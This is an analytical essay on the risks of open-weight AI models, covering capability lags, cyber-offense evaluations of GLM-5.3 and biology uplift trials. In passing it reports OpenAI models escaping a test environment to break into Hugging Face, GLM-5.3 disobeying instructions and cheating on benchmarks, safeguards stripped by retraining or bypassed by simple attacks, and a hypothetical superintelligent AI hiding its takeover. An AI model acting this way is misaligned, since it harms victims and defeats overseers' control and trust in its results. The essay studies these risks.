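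Marginal risk is a better measure than total risk for deciding whether one particular release does harm, but it can miss harm that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model raises the expected harm by 10% over the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the expected harm is 2.6 times as high. OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with existing models, including open ones, and found no substantial additional danger. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, called this baseline a moving target and objected that OpenAI had made the judgment without outside oversight. A fixed baseline, such as the defences and tools of a given year, would show the accumulated increase, but it would also count harm made possible by the first nine releases against the tenth developer.

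Kapoor and colleagues did not present their six points as a complete rule for releases. Their method does not weigh the risks against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Some of the group worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, though most came from universities and non-profits.

The US government took much the same approach. In October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to advise on powerful open-weight models, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, including measurements of the capability lag, to evaluate it against thresholds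 set in advance, and to be ready to act. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* kept open the option of restricting certain classes of weights in the future.

This was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but the agency recognised a serious problem. Proof that a model is dangerous might come only after someone has built or released it. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so the government could restrict only the next one. Monitoring therefore protects people only if tests on closed models give a warning early enough, so the lag between closed and open models matters much more than it did in the earlier debate.

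### The lag as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed using the lag to build defences and called it an adaptation buffer. She was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She agreed with them that AI might soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society was unprepared, but disagreed that permanent restriction was the answer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for society to adapt to advanced AI, alongside efforts to limit what models can do.

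Toner's reason is that once someone reaches a given level of AI ability, matching it becomes cheaper each year. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford it, but a terrorist who wants help with a particular attack needs only a model that is good enough. Toner compared this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. A permanent ban would require ever more surveillance and work less and less well.

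Toner accepted Howard's point that lasting control would be oppressive, but said the world still has to deal with the attacks. She suggested using the interval to secure power grids and other infrastructure, build new tools for cyberdefence, screen orders for dangerous biological materials, improve the detection of disease and stockpile protective equipment. Much of this resembles Buterin's programme of defensive technology. Toner added a deadline, because defenders can see from a closed model roughly what attackers will soon have. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly treated a warning from Anthropic about its own model as an early sign that widely available models with dangerous abilities would follow.

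The time available is easy to write down. If testers can predict an ability w months before the first closed model has it, and open models reach it L months after that, defenders have

w + L months.

With six months of foresight and the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for early 2026, defenders have ten months to prepare. That may be enough to patch important software, but it is very little time to build vaccine factories. Defenders have longer against attackers who have only a laptop, because those attackers must use weaker models.

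Toner wanted to lengthen the buffer through better forecasts and limited delays to open releases. She valued the custom of keeping new models private at first and publishing equivalents months or years later. But nobody is in charge of that custom, and American law does not bind developers such as Moonshot. She also admitted that the buffer might be too short if AI advanced very fast, and said her argument did not cover AI that escapes human control.

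*Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, combines preparation with rules for release. It proposes tiers in which more capable models need stronger evidence of safety before a developer may publish them. The evidence would cover society's defences as well as the model, so a model too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable once those defences improve. This partly answers a question left open by Seger and colleagues, who had advised waiting "at least initially" but had not said how anyone would know when to stop. The proposal would need common standards across countries, which did not exist.

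*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is probably not very useful, since the aim is to help defence in either case. That is right for someone choosing which tools to fund, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model still has to know whether defenders can cope with it now.

A lead for defenders does not help against every danger. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable model for predicting the shapes of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. The lead also disappears once attackers' models are about as good as any model can be at some task. The outcome then depends on whether the task itself favours attack.

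### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft and the other companies that wrote to oppose restrictions on open models in July 2026 used a version of Altman's argument. They argued that attackers were already using advanced AI, so defenders needed models with "comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Open models would let many teams find and repair weaknesses. Closed models weren't a safe alternative, they added, because someone could break into them or misuse them, and they could fail in ways outsiders wouldn't notice. If the whole economy relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure. The government's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 the month before was an example of that risk.

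The signatories made a good case that defenders need strong models, but meeting that need doesn't require giving the models to everybody. A company can offer its best model first to hospitals, banks and the maintainers of important software, as Anthropic did on a small scale with Mythos 5. The signatories' concern about single points of failure partly answers this, since defenders who rely on such an arrangement can lose the model overnight. The arrangement also leaves out defenders whom no company thinks to invite. So the letter is more convincing about who might go without protection than about whether general release reduces successful attacks.

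In a reply that Anthropic published a few days later, Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he argued, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines.

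In terms of the earlier formula, Amodei thought s might hardly fall for biological attacks however many people have AI, while h could be enormous. Bostrom had made the same argument as a thought experiment, but Amodei raised it as a worry about models that companies might soon build. He proposed to settle the question through the compulsory safety tests he favoured, which would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. He thought China might agree to tests for biological weapons because such weapons would endanger China too.

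Testing is a better basis for a decision than either side's assumption, but it would answer only part of the question. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a volunteer with a dangerous task. The offense-defense balance depends just as much on how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak and how many companies would install a patch, which tests of the model alone can't measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. It cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

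Both sides had money at stake. Among the original signatories, Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running open models, and CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to free ones. Amodei denied that shielding American companies from competition had ever been his goal, and his opposition to a ban supports that denial, though compulsory tests could still favour companies that can afford them. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

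### Why Alexander is willing to wait

Alexander had attacked OpenAI's openness from the start, but in an August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten he declined to oppose open weights. He explained that the early critics had not known about scaling (the improvement that comes from training larger models on more data with more compute), so he no longer expects downloading a model to turn anyone into a leading laboratory.

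This makes Dr. Amoral less worrying, but it does not answer Bostrom's objection, because releasing a model still lets many more people misuse the abilities it already has.

On the risk of AI escaping control, he relied on the lag of open models behind closed ones, which he put at about six months. If the closed laboratories learn to align their models, those models will be ahead of any dangerous open one and can help people prepare for it. If the laboratories don't, the best models will already be out of control, so open weights won't be the cause.

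He was more worried about criminals and terrorists, but thought society could afford to wait for what he called the first foreshock, a small disaster that warns of larger ones. He argued that governments resist paying for protection against a future threat, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a disaster. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Safety advocates who demanded a ban immediately would use up their influence and lose anyway. He made an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would try to give no warning before it was ready.

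For biological attacks, he argued that AI would double a terrorist's effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. An attack with AI's help might therefore kill two people instead of one, which would be enough to make governments act. But the median is a poor guide to this danger because it would still be zero if one attack on the list had killed a million people. Such rare attacks account for most of the expected harm in Bostrom's argument.

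The best objection, which Alexander raised himself, is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that AI may go from helping attackers a little to helping them enormously without a warning attack in between. If serious attempts occur at random about once a year, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 86%. If it takes four months, the chance is only 28%. Alexander expected AI to make attempts more frequent, and thought that hacking alone would alarm people enough. That may be so, but a wave of hacks might lead governments to improve computer security without doing anything about vaccines.

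His plan is also weak because a ban after the warning would leave attackers with the copies they already have. Waiting is safe only if the models in circulation when the first small attack happens are too weak to help with a much larger one.

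## Evidence from cybersecurity

If hacking is to provide the early warning that Alexander counts on, signs of it should be visible by now, because attackers and defenders use AI more in computer security than in any other field. Both look for the same flaws, defenders to repair them and attackers to build exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find flaws and build exploits with little human help. By the end of August anyone could download a model that came close to it.

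### How far behind open models are at hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. V4-Pro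 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then.

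AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI trusts the upper figure less because it has only a few simulated networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, the next improvement in general AI agents might close the gap without any training in hacking.

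The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI rented the open models from other hosts, so its actual costs may have been different. A low price helps a charity that wants to check its own website, but it probably helps a criminal more, because he can try thousands of websites and needs only a few to be vulnerable.

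The study's simulated networks had no defenders watching them, no software to block an intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results can't be used to predict how these models would do against a well-run bank. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers have more reason to make that effort.

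### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI published an estimate of a longer lag in October. Barry and a colleague found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability.

Part of the difference may come from the dates used to measure the lag. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe "today's" best open model as equal to the closed models of six to seven months ago. If Epoch counted back from mid-October, it was comparing GLM-5.3 with closed models from about mid-March to mid-April. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out around the end of August, so AISI's method would give a lag of roughly four and a half to five and a half months.

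The models and tests differ too. GLM-5.2 only had to match closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

Two other groups got similar figures. In its own tests, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, as AISI did, but level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). That put GLM-5.2 four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch found the opposite pattern, with a general lag of four months and a longer one in security, so it isn't clear that open models are especially weak or strong at hacking.

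The security group Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, much as Mozilla did for AI in general. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed models by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. Task length also depends on the amount of computation. When the researchers let GPT-5.3-Codex use five times as many tokens, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If open models respond similarly, an attacker could make up for much of the lag by running a cheap model for longer.

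### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had trained the model specifically to find flaws. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 was better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but worse at building exploits for them. Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos. The company argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have such tools too.

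Zhipu spent two weeks on safety tests with selected security partners before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is a small version of the head start for defenders that Toner and Zuckerberg favoured, and it is unusual for an open model. But many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a patch that already exists.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. They tested how well the model could build complete exploits by itself and how easily an attacker could get past its safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, although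 it can also help defenders. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 exploit attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

The exploit results are more worrying than the safeguard results, because nobody expects an open model's safeguards to hold for long. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude's perfect score also calls for some caution, because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards in June. Unlike Zhipu, however, Anthropic could then strengthen its safeguards for everybody.

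Anthropic sells the closed alternative, so outside tests are valuable here. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular also tested the model. GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions, and it reached some correct answers by cheating, so some of its benchmark scores may be too high. Disobedience of this kind is also a bigger problem for honest users than for criminals, who may not care which systems the model attacks. A tester with permission to attack one company's system needs a model that stays inside it.

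On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The point has some force, because a large wave of break-ins would be hard to miss whatever caused it. But victims seldom know which model an attacker used, and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months.

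Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper that advised developers to withhold some weights, gave a different argument for open models in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). She considered preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for them. That argument could be right even if GLM-5.3 helps attackers more than defenders, so it does not support the counterbalance premise.

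### Flaws found and repaired

The best-documented success for defenders involves the web browser Firefox. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in it, more than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them as serious, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth of the number of serious flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The next version of Firefox delivered the fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

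Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal credit to better models and to the engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. A small project without such engineers would have got less from the same model.

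For years, browser makers had hoped only to make attacks too expensive for most people. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this advantage for defenders once they can find nearly every flaw. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to other trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

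All these results came from closed models, mostly ones that companies had lent to defenders they chose. They are strong evidence that AI can help defence but weak evidence that publishing weights does. The largest count for an open model comes from Zhipu, which said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, or about nine per project, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Zhipu said that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old. Zhipu did the counting itself. Many open-source projects also depend on a few volunteers, who can now receive reports much faster than they can deal with them.

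The lending programmes gave defenders a head start. A software developer who writes at jyn.dev praises Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, for finding and fixing flaws before such ability became public. But the developer thinks that period is over, because anyone with some savings can run a smaller version of GLM-5.3 day and night. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that nobody could limit these abilities to well-meaning people any longer. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare.

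### Work that defenders do on their own models

Some defenders say they need open weights because closed models refuse to help with security work. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm that also offers security services, describes this problem in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). A company may hire testers to break into its own systems, or ask them to analyse the tools of an attacker who is already inside. Closed models often refuse to help, even when the testers have written permission, because the requests resemble an attacker's. The firm says running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do such work. Local models also suit cases in which confidential material must not leave the building.

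The same law firm concludes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that restrictions on closed models can leave the victim with weaker tools than the attacker. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and took about ten days to notice what had happened. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible, and its defenders had to work with commercial models that were restricted in exactly the skills they needed.

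Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, drew a different lesson from the incident. In an August blog post, he warned that it showed what ordinary attackers would be able to do within months. He was especially concerned about open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models.

The two lessons are compatible. The incident shows that closed weights don't prevent an accident at the company that holds them, and that models of this strength can do real damage. It is a weaker argument for publishing weights, because a closed company could register defenders in advance and relax the restrictions for them. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for their strongest security models. Mishcon de Reya itself prefers tiered access with real accountability to a choice between unrestricted local models and a closed service that can change without notice.

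### When the repair helps the attacker

Publishing a fix for a software flaw can expose users who have not installed it yet, because anyone who can read the code change may work out what the flaw was. The period between a fix's publication and its installation on users' machines is called the patch gap. In the past, few attackers could exploit this gap because doing so took expert knowledge and a lot of time.

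*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. The model produced a working attack on each version. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Zhipu nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

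These versions followed Mozilla's large repair effort in the spring, so hundreds of extra fixes had not made Firefox safe from a model that anyone could download. But the result does not show that attacks are easy for everybody, because Epoch spent more than $100,000 preparing the experiment. It spent about as much on Google's browser Chrome without success. Every attack on the latest versions of Firefox had relied on the same flaw, which Epoch's researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The researchers made no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

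Open-source programs are particularly exposed to exploits built from security fixes, because their fixes are public from the start. This complicates Zuckerberg's argument that Linux became more secure by being open. But keeping code secret offers only limited protection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish.

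### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) names two of the disclosures. One, PHP2Shell, concerned PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The other concerned GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code.

Once a fix for such a flaw is public, attackers need only a model that can learn from the fix, not one good enough to discover the flaw. Epoch's experiment shows that a downloadable model can sometimes do this. The harm also depends on how quickly people install the fix. A large company has staff who can do so within hours, but a small shop may not know that its website uses PHP.

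The disclosures made Lambert ask whether he had been too relaxed about open models. He describes the month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, though he takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but treats it as weak evidence because criminals were robbing such companies long before AI could help.

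### Patching speed and the lag

The capability lag helps defenders only if they finish in time. Suppose that somebody with the best closed model needs F months to find a flaw and R months to repair it, and that the repair takes another U months to reach users. If open models can find the same flaw L months after closed ones, defenders stay ahead when

F + R + U < L.

If the lag is five months, a browser maker that needs a month to find a flaw, a week to repair it and a week to distribute the fix has more than three months to spare. A hospital whose scanner gets software updates once a year will often receive the fix too late, even if the manufacturer finds and repairs the flaw in a day.

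Once a fix is public, the lag matters much less, because the fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. If they need E days to turn it into an exploit, a user who installs it after U days is exposed for U − E days. In Epoch's experiment, E was between half a day and two days. Firefox and Chrome now publish updates every week, so a fix that becomes public just after one update may leave users exposed for five or six days. An organisation that installs updates once a month may be exposed for four weeks. A longer lag would have delayed a downloadable model that can turn fixes into exploits, but now that people have one, only faster patching reduces the exposure.

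Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready for release, and moving them from test versions to users more quickly. Both measures would help whether or not companies keep publishing weights, but they would do little for software that its maker has abandoned or that nobody is responsible for updating.

So far, public evidence includes more flaws found by defenders than serious attacks traced to open models. But most of the defenders' largest gains came from closed models that only selected users could access, so they can't be credited to wide access. Open models have given small teams and professional testers abilities they could not otherwise rely on. They have also given attackers nearly the same abilities that the best-equipped defenders had a few months earlier. This is probably good for people whose software is patched automatically within days and bad for those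 who wait months for a patch.

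## Evidence from biology

A browser maker can protect hundreds of millions of people with one update, but nobody can protect people from a new virus that way. So critics of wide release, from Bostrom in 2016 to Amodei in Anthropic's July 2026 statement, have often taken their strongest example from biology.

Testing and manufacturing the COVID-19 vaccines took much longer than designing them. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials on tens of thousands of volunteers, and most people waited months more for a dose. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. A million people with open models could each design a vaccine, but they would all have to wait for the same trials and factories. During that wait, infections that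 double every week would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

The counterbalance premise therefore fails here for a different reason than the one Altman's early critics gave. Even if there are many well-equipped defenders who know what to do, they may finish too late. This argument is weaker for defences that people install beforehand, such as Buterin's air filters, because these work on viruses nobody has seen. It also matters only if AI makes an attack considerably easier to prepare, which researchers have been trying to measure since 2023.

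### From plans on paper to work on screen

The first studies were about planning. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had students without scientific training spend an hour asking chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them general guidance, but no comparison group used a search engine, so the exercise could not show marginal risk. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported on an exercise in which teams playing attackers wrote plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI then tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but these differences were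 too small to rule out chance.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that tests AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. That is a large effect, but the tasks were all done on a computer, and a person who can answer a question about an experiment can't necessarily carry it out.

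### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

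The trial had five tasks, which together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless material. The researchers chose in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference.

The other results lean slightly in AI's favour. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues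 later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

A trial this size can miss a real effect when so few people succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virus-makers, but it does little to show that the models gave no help.

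### Later models and trained people

It is unclear how far the result applies to the models of late 2026. Many participants got stuck on a DNA assembly task because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models probably make fewer of these mistakes. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The model scored 52% on a test of practical virology, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it.

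But some of the novices' difficulties had little to do with the information the models could give. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to pick up by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. During the trial, the AI group came to think the models helped less, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. A model with better answers might not remove all of these difficulties, and only a new trial with newer models could show how much it would help.

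The trial can't show much about trained people either. A biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and has already got past the difficulties that stopped 94% of the participants. SecureBio thought GPT-5.5 was probably less helpful to novices because it tended to give general advice and withhold practical detail, but that it might still be useful to experienced people. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents let experts try out far more designs than before. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and hardly any of them want to hurt anyone, so the danger depends on a very small number of people whom no trial has studied.

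Even a large effect in the laboratory might raise the overall risk by less than one would expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That is only informed opinion, but it suggests they saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

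### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Hong and colleagues used closed models that were unmodified except for the missing filters. A developer of open weights also has to consider what the model could do after an attacker modifies it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI assessed this for the larger gpt-oss model before releasing it.

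They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability hardly suffered. Then they trained it further on biology questions and on using a web browser to research them.

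The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It was generally somewhat better than the other open models, but on most of the tests, one of them already came close to or matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. In separate tests run with SecureBio, the retrained model was about level with o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

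OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing the models. The company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

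The second conclusion is fairly solid. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models, so their comparison understated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. The first conclusion is less reassuring. OpenAI had treated its own closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High only the month before, so an open model did not need to be much better to reach that level. All the tests were also questions on a screen. Judging by the later laboratory trial, such tests probably exaggerate what a novice can do with a model, which supports the case for the release.

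A careful test protects the public only from the model tested. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. By then, people had also posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Retraining removes refusals so easily because the knowledge they withheld is still in the weights. The alternative is to keep a model from learning it at all by filtering the training text. In the filtering experiment that Casper described in his talk, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

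Their filter removed documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which made up about 8% of the main training set. For the last phase of training, the researchers also tried a less strict version, in which a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than guessing on one form of a test about biological threats.

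The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. Filtering also remained effective after harmless retraining, such as a business might do to adapt a model to its own documents. A competing method, which disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working under the same retraining.

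The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. An attacker who can afford $100 can also afford $1,000, so O'Brien and colleagues hope instead that attackers will struggle to find good training text. The documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the material was fairly harmless and assembled for research.

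Adding the scrambling method made filtered models less able to use a dangerous text supplied in the prompt, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined retraining with such a text. They note that someone who can find the right text may not need the model. This point is less reassuring for a very capable model, which could combine and apply information from texts much better than a novice could.

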